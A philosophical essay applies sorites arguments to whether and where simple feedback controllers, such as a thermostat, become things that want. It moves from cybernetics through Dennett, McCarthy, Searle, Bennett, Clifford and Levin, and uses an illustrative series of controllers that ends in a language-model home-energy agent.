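# Sorites arguments about where feedback control ends and wanting begins

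## The sorites paradox, feedback control and the word "wants"

The sorites paradox is a puzzle about words without sharp boundaries, and its name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain to something that is not a heap never seems to make it one. So two grains do not make a heap, nor do three, and repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC, and notes that the Sceptics later used it against the Stoics' claims to knowledge.

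A sorites argument reaches an absurd conclusion through many small steps, each of which seems harmless. Such arguments rely on vague predicates, which have clear cases, clear non-cases and no evident line between them. "Bald", "tall" and "old" are the usual examples. A man with thinning hair is a borderline case of "bald" because the word neither clearly applies to him nor clearly fails to. Verbs can be vague too, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists "love" and "hate" as examples.

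"Want" looks like another such word. People say a thermostat wants nothing. If a device wants nothing, the argument goes, adding one more loop of wiring or a little memory won't make it want something. Repeating this step often enough leads to the conclusion that no machine wants anything, however elaborate, and perhaps no animal does either. The same kind of argument can start from people, who plainly want things, and take away a little at a time until it concludes that a thermostat wants a warm room. In these arguments, "wanting" means having a desire, whether or not the thing that has it also feels anything.

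### The heap argument in three forms

The simplest form is a chain of conditionals:

- 1 grain does not make a heap.
- If 1 grain does not make a heap, 2 grains do not.
- If 2 grains do not make a heap, 3 grains do not.
- (and so on, up to) If 999,999 grains do not make a heap, 1,000,000 do not.
- Therefore 1,000,000 grains do not make a heap.

The argument uses only one rule of logic, modus ponens, which derives "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". A critic who denies a premise has to find fault with one of 999,999 conditionals, each of which looks as plausible as its neighbours.

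A second form packs the whole chain into one general claim. Write H(n) for "n grains make a heap" and ¬ for "not":

- ¬H(1)
- For every n, if ¬H(n) then ¬H(n+1)
- Therefore, for every n, ¬H(n)

The middle line is a tolerance premise, the claim that one small change never turns a thing that lacks a property into a thing that has it. The premise is attractive only while we compare neighbouring cases, and it is easier to attack than the chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* recounts the logician George Boolos's point that a premise of this kind implies the same about enormous changes. If it is true, then so is "if 1 grain does not make a heap, a million grains do not", which hardly anyone would accept on its own.

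Rejecting the premise that a single grain never makes the difference commits us to a sharp boundary, as the line-drawing form of the paradox shows. One grain does not make a heap and a million grains do, so there must be a smallest number of grains, k, that makes a heap. This means that k−1 grains are not a heap, but adding one more makes them one. Nobody disputes the premises of this argument. Its conclusion is very hard to believe, though not obviously false in the way that "a million grains do not make a heap" is. In a spoken version, the forced march, a questioner takes someone through the piles one by one and asks for a verdict on each. The person answering must either change the verdict between two piles that look alike or keep the first verdict all the way to the end.

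### How a thermostat works

Feedback control is measuring a quantity, comparing it with a target, called the set point, and acting to shrink the difference. PNNL's *What is the thermostat dead band?*, a help page from a US national laboratory, gives a set point of 70 degrees Fahrenheit and a "dead band" of 2 degrees as typical for a house. The dead band is the range below the set point in which the thermostat does not turn on the furnace. As the room cools from 70 to 69, the furnace stays off. At 68 a switch closes and the furnace starts. It keeps running as the room warms back through 69, until the switch opens at 70. Without the dead band, the furnace would start and stop every few moments.

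At 69 degrees, the furnace is off if the temperature is falling and on if it is rising, so the temperature alone does not determine what the device does. The position of the switch carries one bit of information about the recent past. Even the simplest thermostat therefore has a sort of memory, which matters for anyone who argues that wanting begins with memory.

The comparison between thermostats and people is as old as the science of feedback. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener described the house thermostat as a chain of feedback with no human link, and he described picking up a cigarette in much the same terms. In his account, we do not will particular muscles to move, and some measure of how much of the task remains undone regulates the motion. He also likened the violent temperature swings caused by a badly designed thermostat to the tremor of a patient with an injured cerebellum, whose hand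 shakes when he reaches for something.

### The 1943 classification of purposeful behaviour

Wiener had already worked on this comparison with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when the shell arrived. The paper classifies behaviour only by an object's inputs and outputs, leaving aside its inner structure.

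They first divided behaviour into active behaviour, for which the object supplies the energy, and passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown object. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this test, while a roulette wheel is designed not to. A clock also fails because its movement tends toward no final condition, even though its maker had a purpose.

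Purposeful behaviour then divides according to whether signals from the goal correct it along the way. A frog striking at a fly gets no signal from the fly once the strike has begun, whereas a machine that steers by its target's light gets one continuously. Behaviour corrected in this way may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows whatever it reacts to, but a cat runs toward where the mouse is about to be. The cat's chase is first-order prediction, and throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order because the thrower must also predict the stone's path. Rosenblueth and his co-authors thought that other mammals might be limited to low orders of prediction and that this might be part of what sets humans apart.

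The paper never mentions a thermostat, but its scheme is easy to apply to one. The classification depends on what we count as part of the object. If we include the furnace, the object's behaviour is active, purposeful, corrected by feedback and not predictive. The box on the wall alone only controls energy that comes from elsewhere, so its behaviour is passive by the paper's definition. A heater on a timer, like the clock, is not purposeful. The 1943 scheme therefore does identify a step between the timer and the thermostat, since behaviour becomes purposeful once a thermometer is added.

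Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition of purposeful behaviour was "relatively vague" and kept the concept because they found it useful, so their account should not be read as a discovery about wanting. They also based the concept on voluntary action, where a person selects a purpose, such as drinking from a glass, and the muscles follow. It is not clear what in a thermostat corresponds to selecting a purpose, since someone else turns the dial. One can accept that a thermostat is purposeful in their sense and still deny that it wants a warm room.

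### A series of controllers

Many possible machines lie between a timer and a person. The series below, invented for illustration, consists of controllers for heating one house, each made by adding one feature to the previous one.

| Device | Addition | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | none: a heater on a timer | Burns for 8 minutes in every 30, whatever the temperature |
| C1 | a thermometer and a set point (a thermostat) | Starts heating at 68 degrees and stops at 70 |
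| C2 | a second loop | The room's error sets a target for the temperature of the radiator water, and an inner loop holds the water at that target |
| C3 | a memory of past error | Heats for longer if the room has repeatedly ended up too cold |
| C4 | a learning rule | Adjusts its own settings according to how well earlier heating worked |
| C5 | a learned predictive model | Forecasts the room's temperature hours ahead from the weather and the heater's output |
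| C6 | a search over plans | Runs many heating schedules through the model and carries out the one with the best score |
| C7 | a language-model agent that runs the house | Turns requests in ordinary words into settings and schedules, using prices, forecasts and a calendar |

All of these are realistic. The timer's figures come from *Design of a Comfortable Home HVAC Thermostat* (Haidekker, 2014), which gives 8 minutes of furnace time in every 30 as an example of a schedule that might keep a house's temperature steady under certain conditions. The fixed schedule fails when the weather changes, which is why C1 needs a thermometer. Ships have long used the arrangement in C2. In a simplified analysis of steering by gyrocompass, Wiener showed that a loop in which the course error sets the speed at which the rudder turns cannot be made stable on its own, and that adding a second feedback loop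 for the rudder's angle makes the steering stable.

C4 to C6 have counterparts in commercial and experimental energy management, where some controllers learn by trial and error and others repeatedly optimise a schedule over a forecast. C7 is the newest. El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl (2025), in *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System*, had language models schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger, inferring when the car had to be ready from the title and time of a calendar entry. One of their three models matched the cheapest possible schedule. The other two managed single appliances but had trouble coordinating all three. Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, tested five models over seven days and found that the agents captured 96.7 to 98.0 percent of the savings a perfect schedule would make compared with a simple off-peak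 timer. They also found models that explained a deadline correctly and then committed a schedule that broke it. Unlike a thermostat, C7 provides words as well as behaviour as evidence, and the two can conflict.

Eight devices are too few for a proper sorites argument, which needs neighbours that differ only slightly, and a whole search procedure is not a slight difference. But most of the steps break up into smaller ones. Take the memory in C3. At the end of each half-hour cycle, Haidekker's controller adjusts its basic burning time by a fixed fraction of the cycle for each degree (Celsius, in this design) by which the room falls short:

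change in burning time = 30 minutes × k × error

If k is zero, there is no memory of this kind. If k is 0.01 (a made-up value, though Haidekker says it should be very small) and the room ends a cycle half a degree too cold, the next burn lasts nine seconds longer. If k is 0.001, it lasts less than one second longer. It would be odd to say that a desire begins with one more second of burning gas. The search in C6 can also grow in small steps, from comparing two plans to comparing three and so on.

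A more serious worry is that the series varies too many things. A sorites series has to run along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, as the number of grains more or less does for "heap". The controllers differ in sensing, memory, learning and foresight, and nobody has settled which of these count toward wanting or how to weigh them against each other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this sort of unclarity multidimensional, and gives "intelligent" as an example. A sceptic can go further and say that none of the additions is relevant to wanting, just as growing taller is irrelevant to going bald. If so, the tolerance premise is true of the controllers simply because the additions make no difference to wanting, and extending the series in the same way would never produce something that wants.

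### The same argument about "wants"

A sorites series also needs an undisputed case at each end. C0 can serve as the bottom case, and is a safer choice than C1 because some people credit thermostats with purposes and even desires. The top case has to be a human householder who comes home cold and wants the room to be warm, rather than C7, because people dispute whether a language-model agent wants anything.

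Once all the small steps are filled in, we can number the members of the series from 0 (the timer) to N (the householder) and write W(n) for "member n wants something". The chain of conditionals starts from ¬W(0), adds "if ¬W(0) then ¬W(1)" and so on, and concludes ¬W(N), which means that the householder wants nothing. The general form replaces the chain with a tolerance premise, "for every n, if ¬W(n) then ¬W(n+1)". The line-drawing form starts from ¬W(0) and W(N), and concludes that some member wants nothing while the next one wants something. Anyone who rejects the tolerance premise can expect to be asked which component makes the difference.

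The argument also works in reverse. "If member n wants nothing, neither does member n+1" is logically equivalent to "if member n+1 wants something, so does member n", so no second premise about taking parts away is needed. If we start with the householder, who wants something, and apply the premise N times, we conclude that the timer and everything in between want something too. If we start with the timer, the same tolerance premise leads to the conclusion that nothing in the series wants anything.

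These four claims cannot all be true: the timer wants nothing, the householder wants something, one small change never makes the difference, and the ordinary rules of logic hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts responses to any sorites into four types: deny that logic applies to vague words, reject a premise, deny that the argument is valid, or accept the paradox and conclude that the vague word is incoherent or true of nothing. A few philosophers have accepted the paradox for "heap" and "bald". Someone could do the same for "wants", but the tolerance premise would not be a good reason to, since it supports the conclusion that the timer wants something just as strongly. They would need an independent reason to be more certain that the timer wants nothing than that they themselves want something.

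If the series stopped at C7, the uphill argument would end in "C7 wants nothing", which plenty of people already believe. There would be no paradox, and the argument might pass for a proof. But if the series continues to the householder, the same premise leads to the unacceptable conclusion that the householder wants nothing. Anyone who relies on the premise as far as C7 therefore has to explain why it is safe up to that point and not beyond.

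The downhill argument has the opposite problem. It has to cross the gap before it reaches C7. The householder has a body to keep alive, a childhood and a capacity to feel the cold, and there is no obvious way to remove any of these in small steps. If wanting depends on something in that gap, then none of the eight controllers wants anything, and the difference between them and us may not be a matter of small steps.

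### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Sorites arguments about wanting raise three separate questions: whether the change from feedback control to wanting is gradual, whether the word "wants" is vague, and whether we know where the line is. People often answer one and assume they have answered the others.

A gradual change can cross a sharp line. A room cools continuously, yet there is a moment when it first reaches 68 degrees and the thermostat's switch closes. So the fact that controllers can improve by tiny increments doesn't show that "wants" has no exact boundary. An abrupt change, in turn, doesn't guarantee a clear answer about whether a word applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him. The cut takes a single stroke, but the meaning of "decapitate" doesn't settle the question. Adding a whole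 planning module to C5 might likewise leave it unclear whether "wants" applies.

A word can also be broad without being vague. "Wants" covers thirst, ambition and a child's desire for a toy, but that range does not by itself make it vague. "Prime number", for example, covers infinitely many numbers and has no borderline cases.

Some cases are borderline only until we find a better method of inquiry. Anatomists can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, even if the place isn't obvious to the rest of us. Such a case is borderline relative to a method, whereas an absolute borderline case would resist every possible inquiry. We might be unsure whether a sealed box on the wall wants anything simply because we don't know what is inside. For the controllers in the series, though, we can suppose that we have the full wiring diagram and program of each. If we still hesitate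 over C4, more engineering data will probably not help. A better theory of desire might still locate the line for "wants", as anatomy does for "tail", so our failure to find one so far is weak evidence that none exists.

### Three replies

Epistemicism is the view that a vague word has a sharp boundary, but we cannot know where it is. It implies that one small addition in the series turns a thing that wants nothing into one that wants something, and that we cannot find out which addition it is.

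Supervaluationism is the view that a sentence is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. Each such way is called a precisification, and a sentence that is true on all of them is called supertrue. Every precisification of "wants" puts a line somewhere in the series, so it is true that there is a line. But different precisifications put the line in different places, so it is not true of any particular step that the line falls there.

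According to degree theory, sentences with vague words can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. "This controller wants the room warm" might become slightly truer with each relevant addition to the controller. On a common version of the theory, each conditional in the chain is slightly less than fully true, and the shortfalls add up.

Contextualism is one of several other replies. It holds that what a vague word applies to shifts with the speaker's context, so a speaker going through the series can change their verdict without drawing a line between any two neighbouring cases.

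## Dennett's thermostat: adding senses and skills one at a time

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett builds a series much like C0 to C7. He starts with a household thermostat, adds one sense or skill at a time, and ends with people. He finds no point in the series where a device that merely reacts becomes one that really represents its surroundings. His subject is mainly belief, so anyone using the series to argue about wanting has to check how much of it carries over.

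### The intentional stance

Dennett's account of belief and desire begins with three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or chips, though the prediction fails if somebody fills the clock with liquid helium. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

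Dennett gives rules for deciding which beliefs and desires to attribute to a system. He assumes that it believes the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available, and he requires a special explanation for any false belief. He assumes that people want survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, along with whatever they believe is good for them or is the best means to something else they want. An intentional system is one whose behaviour this method predicts "reliably and voluminously", and in Dennett's view being such a system is all it takes to be a believer in the fullest sense.

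One objection to Dennett's method is that its usefulness depends on who is predicting. An engineer who understands a thermostat has no need to talk about its beliefs. Following an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick, Dennett imagines Martians who find us as simple as engineers find thermostats and can predict our every movement from physics. He thinks we would still be believers, and not only from the point of view of slower minds. The Martians could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors and still miss that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. That pattern exists whether or not anyone looks for it, so although we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, how well it works is a matter of fact.

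### The lectern

The method works well on people, most other mammals and chess computers. It also works to some extent on clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician told Dennett always wants to find the best way to ground. Dennett refuses to take the natural next step of separating the things that really have beliefs and desires from those we only treat as if they had them. He calls that task a "Sisyphean labor" that could be ended only by fiat.

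Dennett still has to exclude some things, such as the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. But we already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we made up a belief and a desire to match. The intentional stance adds no predictive power here, so Dennett doesn't count the lectern among the things that have beliefs and desires.

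The same test separates the bottom two devices in the controller series. Saying that the timer, C0, wants to burn for 8 minutes in every 30 only restates its schedule. But someone who knows only that the thermostat, C1, wants the room at about 70 degrees can predict that the furnace will run more in a cold snap and will start if somebody leaves a window open in winter. An engineer could get all of this from the wiring diagram, so describing the thermostat as wanting something gives only a small predictive advantage.

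Dennett can therefore refuse to separate real wanters from as-if ones without attributing minds to furniture. But this leaves the lower boundary vague, because the intentional strategy can improve predictions by a lot or a little. He admits that in his worst cases it works only "a little bit" and for the wrong reasons. There are also borderline cases of predicting behavior "reliably and voluminously".

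### From dummy contents to beliefs about heat

Dennett begins the thermostat passage by granting the device, half in jest, about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. It might believe that the room is too hot or too cold, that the boiler is running or not, and that it should start the boiler if it wants more warmth. He then takes most of this back, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and replaces the words with letters. The device can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K.

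Dennett uses letters because the same mechanism could do other jobs. With a different sensor and output, it could regulate the amount of water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its internal workings would be the same, so they can't be what makes its states about temperature. Our only reason for saying that one of those states is about a particular boiler is that the mechanism is connected to that boiler.

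Dennett then enriches the connections by giving the device an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering occupants and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. He adds some geography, so that it can conclude it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. He also has it choose the boiler fuel, buy it from the cheapest and most reliable dealer, and check the weather stripping.

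Each addition rules out some of the other jobs. Being able to see people shivering doesn't help control a water tank, and neither do facts about Winnipeg help regulate the speed of a train. The additions also connect with one another. A state that once only closed a switch can now follow from the sight of someone shivering, or from a place and a date, and can lead to an order for fuel.

Dennett also describes this in terms borrowed from logic, where a model matches symbols to things in the world. The bare thermostat's internal states have many satisfactory models, including temperature, water level and speed, and each added sense or skill leaves fewer. Eventually only one remains in practice, though others are always possible in principle. Dennett says that the device then has beliefs about heat and about this very room, because we cannot imagine another place where it would work.

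Dennett credits the computer scientist John McCarthy with an analogy to codebreaking. A very short coded message may have several solutions that make sense, but a long one almost never does. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) concluded that a reasonably elaborate robot will likewise have only one interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals.

This measure is different from versatility. A simple controller moved from a radiator to a water tank goes on exactly as before. A householder could also take a job running a water tank, but would notice the change, so people are not as interchangeable as thermostats.

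By this measure, some of the improvements in the controller series add very little. C2's second loop is as good for steering ships as for heating radiators, C3's memory of past error would suit a tank equally well, and C6's search could run on a model of almost anything. C5's forecasts of the weather and of this particular house add more, as do C7's calendar and energy prices. A controller can therefore get much better at its job without its states becoming more definitely about heat. Anyone who thinks memory or planning is what matters for wanting needs a different series from Dennett's.

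### Which premise Dennett accepts

Dennett concludes that there is "no magic moment" in the passage from a simple thermostat to a system that really represents its world. To put this as a sorites, number the devices from 0 (the bare thermostat) to N (a person) and write R(n) for "member n really represents the world around it":

- ¬R(0)
- For every n, if ¬R(n) then ¬R(n+1)
- Therefore ¬R(N)

A magic moment would be a step at which ¬R(n) and R(n+1) are both true. In ordinary logic, denying that any such step exists is the same as asserting the second line. Taken at his word, Dennett therefore accepts the tolerance premise. People are his standard example of believers, so he clearly rejects the conclusion and has to reject the first line. He does so in his next sentence, where he credits the simple thermostat with a "minimally demanding" representation of the world. Fancier thermostats have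 more demanding ones, household robots still more demanding ones, and eventually we reach ourselves.

This reply avoids the paradox easily. If every member of the series represents the world at least a little, the tolerance premise is true only because its "if" clause is never true. But the paradox returns for a more specific claim. Dennett denies that the bare thermostat has any concept of heat but says that the enriched device has beliefs about heat. If we replace R with "has beliefs about heat", he can no longer reject the first line. Suppose the number of other jobs the device could do falls one at a time from a thousand to none. It is hard to believe that ruling out one particular job, such as controlling the humidity in a museum, gives the device its first belief about heat.

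Here Dennett has to reject either the tolerance premise or the logic. He writes that the differences between thermostats and people "are of degree", which suggests that each addition makes the claim a little truer. "No magic moment" would then mean only that no step matters far more than its neighbours. He doesn't develop this into a theory of vagueness. He adds that the difference in degree is enormous, so understanding how a thermostat works inside helps us very little in understanding how a person does.

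*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post about agency in AI systems, draws on Dennett's essay to recommend asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, given what we know about it, instead of asking whether it is one. This works well if we only care about prediction. Someone who thinks there is a further fact about whether a thermostat believes or wants anything will feel that the post has replaced the original question with a different one.

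### McCarthy's three beliefs and Searle's objection

McCarthy (1979) had already defended ascribing beliefs to thermostats in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. He called it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought ascribing beliefs to a simple thermostat was legitimate but not very useful, and insisted on it "partly as a provocation".

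McCarthy's thermostat has three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. Unlike Dennett's, it has no belief about whether the heat is on. It doesn't understand the concept "too cold" either, since the structure of that phrase belongs to our language. McCarthy proposed several criteria for ascribing beliefs, including consistency, a good fit between the machine's behaviour and its supposed goals, and economy. Economy rules out ascribing beliefs to a stone, because we can explain why it does nothing without them. McCarthy also found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, which are more complex than thermostats, so complexity isn't enough.

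McCarthy found more use for ascribing beliefs to thermostats when the upstairs of his house got too hot. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. In fact, a controller had tried to turn off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. He imagined a better system that would know when its actions had failed and report the fault. In *Notes on article for Psychology Today*, McCarthy (1983) planned to keep elaborating the thermostat until it was hard to describe without mental terms, which is close to what Dennett did.

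The philosopher John Searle thought the thermostat was a counterexample to the whole approach. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he wrote that the study of the mind starts from facts such as people having beliefs and thermostats lacking them, so a theory that denies this is false. He asked readers to consider what it would take for a piece of metal on the wall to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. If McCarthy were right, Searle added, "the mind is everywhere", and the theory could not explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers.

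McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had never ascribed beliefs to all machinery, only to systems where beliefs are the best way to express what someone knows about them. For example, a child can understand that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which we include in our number system even though we would not need one if we only counted sets that small.

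This is a good answer to the charge that mind is everywhere, because McCarthy has grounds for excluding stones, just as Dennett has for excluding the lectern. McCarthy also never said that thermostats had nervous or superstitious beliefs. In a later draft, McCarthy (1983) rejected a "yes-or-no attitude towards mind" and proposed ascribing mental qualities piecemeal. But neither he nor Dennett offers much to someone who, like Searle, treats the thermostat's lack of beliefs as a fact that any theory has to fit. Searle accepts the first line of the sorites above, which Dennett rejects.

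Searle also denied that adding senses and limbs would help. His paper describes the Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows English rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and gives perfect answers without understanding a word. If, unknown to this person, some of the symbols came from a robot's camera and others moved its arms, the person would still only be matching shapes. Searle concludes that the robot has no beliefs, desires or other states that are about anything. If he is right, giving Dennett's thermostat an eye and an ear brings it no closer to wanting anything. Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees, and said that he understood French better than German. But he put the computer's understanding at zero, and adding more steps that each contribute nothing would leave it there.

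Dennett responds by looking at the whole system rather than at the person or mechanism manipulating the symbols. In his view, an internal state is a representation because of its role in regulating the behaviour of an intentional system. He can also tell Searle that minds differ from thermostats in the number and variety of their connections to the world, which is a large difference even if no sharp line separates the two.

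Searle's side has another argument, which Nanay (2006) counts among the most influential against thinking computers. It holds that our thoughts are about things in their own right, while a computer's states are about things only because of what its programmer had in mind. Dennett replies that the meaning of our thoughts is derived too. Bennett (1993) explains in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that Dennett thinks a machine has desires only because of what its owners want it for, and an animal only because of what evolution selected its features to do. Bennett was unconvinced, pointing out that people explained one another by beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution.

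### From richer belief to richer desire

The thermostat passage is almost entirely about belief. Dennett grants the device "fewer desires" but doesn't list them, and his examples mention wanting only once, within a belief about what to do if the device wants the room warmer. When he replaces the contents with letters, the words for the room, the boiler and the cold disappear, but "believe" and "want" remain. The senses and skills he then adds restore meaning to the letters. They can't show that the set point is a want, because Dennett assumed that from the start.

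Dennett's argument does apply to what a want is about. Once the device can do only one job, its target is the warmth of this room and no longer just some value of F. But a more definite want isn't necessarily more of a want. A collector may have a mild wish for one particular stamp, while a starving person is desperate for anything to eat.

The rules for attributing desires give a similar result. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011) quotes a version in which a system has the desires it ought to have given its biological needs. A thermostat has no such needs, so its purpose has to come from the people who use it, and they want the room at 70 degrees both before and after Dennett adds the eye and the geography. The rules do give the enriched device new desires, such as finding a cheap dealer or keeping the weather stripping in good repair, but these are all desires for means of keeping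 the room at that temperature.

Buying fuel also introduces something like strength of desire. If the device will pay one dollar but not two for another degree of warmth, we can say how much warmth matters to it compared with money. But the owner could set that limit with a second dial.

Bennett's work offers a better reason to think that the set point itself becomes more of a want. He proposed a "unity condition", under which we may explain behaviour by a want only if the want unites episodes that otherwise have little in common. An animal might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so we can describe the whole pattern without mentioning a desire for food. A second animal might respond to many kinds of situation in different ways that have nothing in common except that they tend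 to get it food. We can't describe that pattern without mentioning food. The bare thermostat is like the first animal. Bennett offered the condition partly to stop Dennett from "skidding down to where the thermostats are".

The enriched thermostat does much better. It may respond to a thermometer, a shivering occupant or a complaint by turning on the boiler, ordering fuel or checking the seals around the windows, and only the goal of a warm room ties these together. The unity condition also shows why skills matter. A device with every sense on Dennett's list that can only open and close a switch has plenty to form beliefs about, but no new way to act on them. A device with only a thermometer but several remedies orders fuel if the boiler doesn't warm the room, and checks the seals if that fails. It has less information but will try one thing after another to reach its target, which is closer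 to what we ordinarily mean by wanting something. Neither device fully meets Bennett's condition, which requires variety in both the situations and the responses.

Bennett conceded that meeting his condition is a matter of degree, though he thought that some things do not meet it at all. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, asked how flexible a system must be to count as a real intentional system, and suggested that what one theorist calls a unifying goal, another may consider an inflated name for a list of reflexes. He also said that no system, "human or otherwise", is a real intentional system as opposed to an approximate one. All of them fall short of an ideal, as every actual bearing falls short of a frictionless one. If "wants" required that ideal, the word would not apply even to the householder at the top of the series. But this would not show that the householder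 wants nothing in the ordinary sense, so it does not help the sceptic about machines.

McCarthy doubted that belief and desire have to grow together. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a response to a draft of Dennett's essay, he wrote that he was not entirely convinced that attributing beliefs always requires attributing goals. A weather station that tracks conditions across a county but controls nothing might be an example of rich belief without any wanting. In his main paper he had suggested treating a machine's goals as beliefs of the form "It would be good if ...", which would make every want a kind of belief. But this doesn't make the set point more of a want in the enriched thermostat, since "It would be good if the room were OK" fits the simple one equally well.

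Dennett holds that if attributing a desire for a warm room reliably predicts what the enriched device does in a wide range of situations, then it wants a warm room, and there is no further question to answer. Stich calls this instrumentalism, meaning that beliefs and desires are tools for prediction and need not correspond to anything inside the system, though in 1981 Dennett preferred to call himself a mild realist. Stich illustrates the view with Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, built to act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's, while Sally gets the same results by a quite different computation. From the intentional stance, all three want the same things. Someone who thinks a desire is a particular kind of internal state would need to look inside Sally before agreeing, and inside the thermostat too, however many senses and skills it has.

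## Levin's hybrids: filling the gap between any two creatures

The controller series jumps from C7, a language-model agent, to a person with a body to keep alive. Dennett's thermostat leaves the same gap, since it gains senses and skills but no living tissue. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, the developmental biologist Michael Levin (2022) argues that engineers can fill any such gap with creatures that are partly grown and partly built.

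Levin calls his framework TAME, after the paper's title. He uses "cognition" broadly, to cover learning from experience, solving problems and making decisions based on preferences, so his argument is about wanting as well as believing. Some of the creatures he has in mind already exist. Researchers have connected animal brains to robots in place of the animals' own bodies, and a dish of neurons has learned to fly a simulated aircraft. Levin describes a range from a human brain driving an assistive device (95 percent human, 5 percent machine) to a robot carrying some cultured human brain cells (5 percent human, 95 percent machine). He says engineers could make any mixture in between, and asks where anyone would draw the line.

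### The argument in steps

Levin does not number his claims, but they fit together like this:

1. For any difference that supposedly separates a creature with true preferences from one with none, engineers can build intermediate forms.
2. In particular, a robot can contain any percentage of living cells, and at no percentage does the whole system start to have preferences.
3. No parent without true cognition bears a child that has it, and no embryo changes abruptly from having no preferences to having them.
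4. So no line separates creatures with true preferences from creatures with none.
5. People have true preferences.
6. So preferences extend downwards, in simpler and simpler forms, to some minimal case.
7. The minimal case is a homeostatic circuit, which holds a quantity near a set point, as a thermostat does.

The claim about parents and children is a tolerance premise, applied to generations instead of grains. Anyone who starts with a distant ancestor that had no cognition and applies the premise at each generation has to conclude that nobody alive today has any. Levin avoids this conclusion as Dennett did, by denying that the series starts with no cognition.

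### Clifford's argument from descent

The claim about parents and children is much older than biotechnology. The mathematician William Kingdon Clifford used a version of it to argue that something like consciousness accompanies all matter. His argument appears in *Body and Mind with Other Essays*, whose title lecture dates from 1874.

Clifford described two routes from the eye to the hand. A message may go almost straight through, as when we blink at a sudden movement, or it may take a slower "loop-line" through the cerebral hemispheres, which involves deliberation. More of a cat's messages go straight through than ours do, and the loop shrinks further in simpler animals. But Clifford thought mental facts were entirely different from physical ones, so the first appearance of consciousness would have been an enormous jump, and nobody can say where in the line of descent it happened. He concluded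 that even the amoeba-like cells in our blood have something of the same nature as consciousness, though inconceivably simple. Since life arose from inorganic matter by continuous steps, he extended this conclusion to every moving particle.

He did not conclude that everything has a mind. A brain has definite channels, and disturbances that occur together form links between them, whereas the space between the planets has no such channels or links. Levin similarly thinks that biological organisation adds up to more of a mind, but that piling particles into a rock does not.

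Clifford argues that because there was no jump, there was always something, but this doesn't follow. A parked car's speed rises from zero without a jump when it pulls away, and wanting could have grown from nothing in the same way. Clifford could answer that even the faintest feeling is a different kind of thing from motion, so any amount of it would be a jump. That is a serious answer about consciousness, but it is weaker for wanting, because if a want is a matter of how a creature controls what it does, the first want need not have been a new kind of thing.

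In January 1878 a reviewer in The Spectator quoted a later version of the argument, in which Clifford admits that by the time we get to the tunicates (sea squirts and their relatives) we see no reason to infer consciousness. Only his belief in continuity takes him further. The reviewer complained that Clifford rejected much that had good evidence, yet easily believed "the most wonderful things". William James explained the argument's appeal in a chapter reproduced by Classics in the History of Psychology. He wrote that evolution accounts for brains as rearrangements of old atoms, with nothing new added, and that its opponents had seized on consciousness as the exception.

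Most of the creatures in Clifford's line of descent are dead, but Levin's engineers can make the missing members to order and choose which difference to vary.

### From "no line found" to "no line"

Levin writes that no quantity of living cells pushes a system over the line because there is no line, then qualifies this in brackets: "at least, no convincing line has been proposed". The bracketed claim is much weaker, and the argument depends on the original claim that no line exists.

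Even if engineers could make every mixture of cells and machinery, a line between feedback control and wanting might still fall somewhere among them, just as a thermostat switches on at a definite moment while the room cools continuously.

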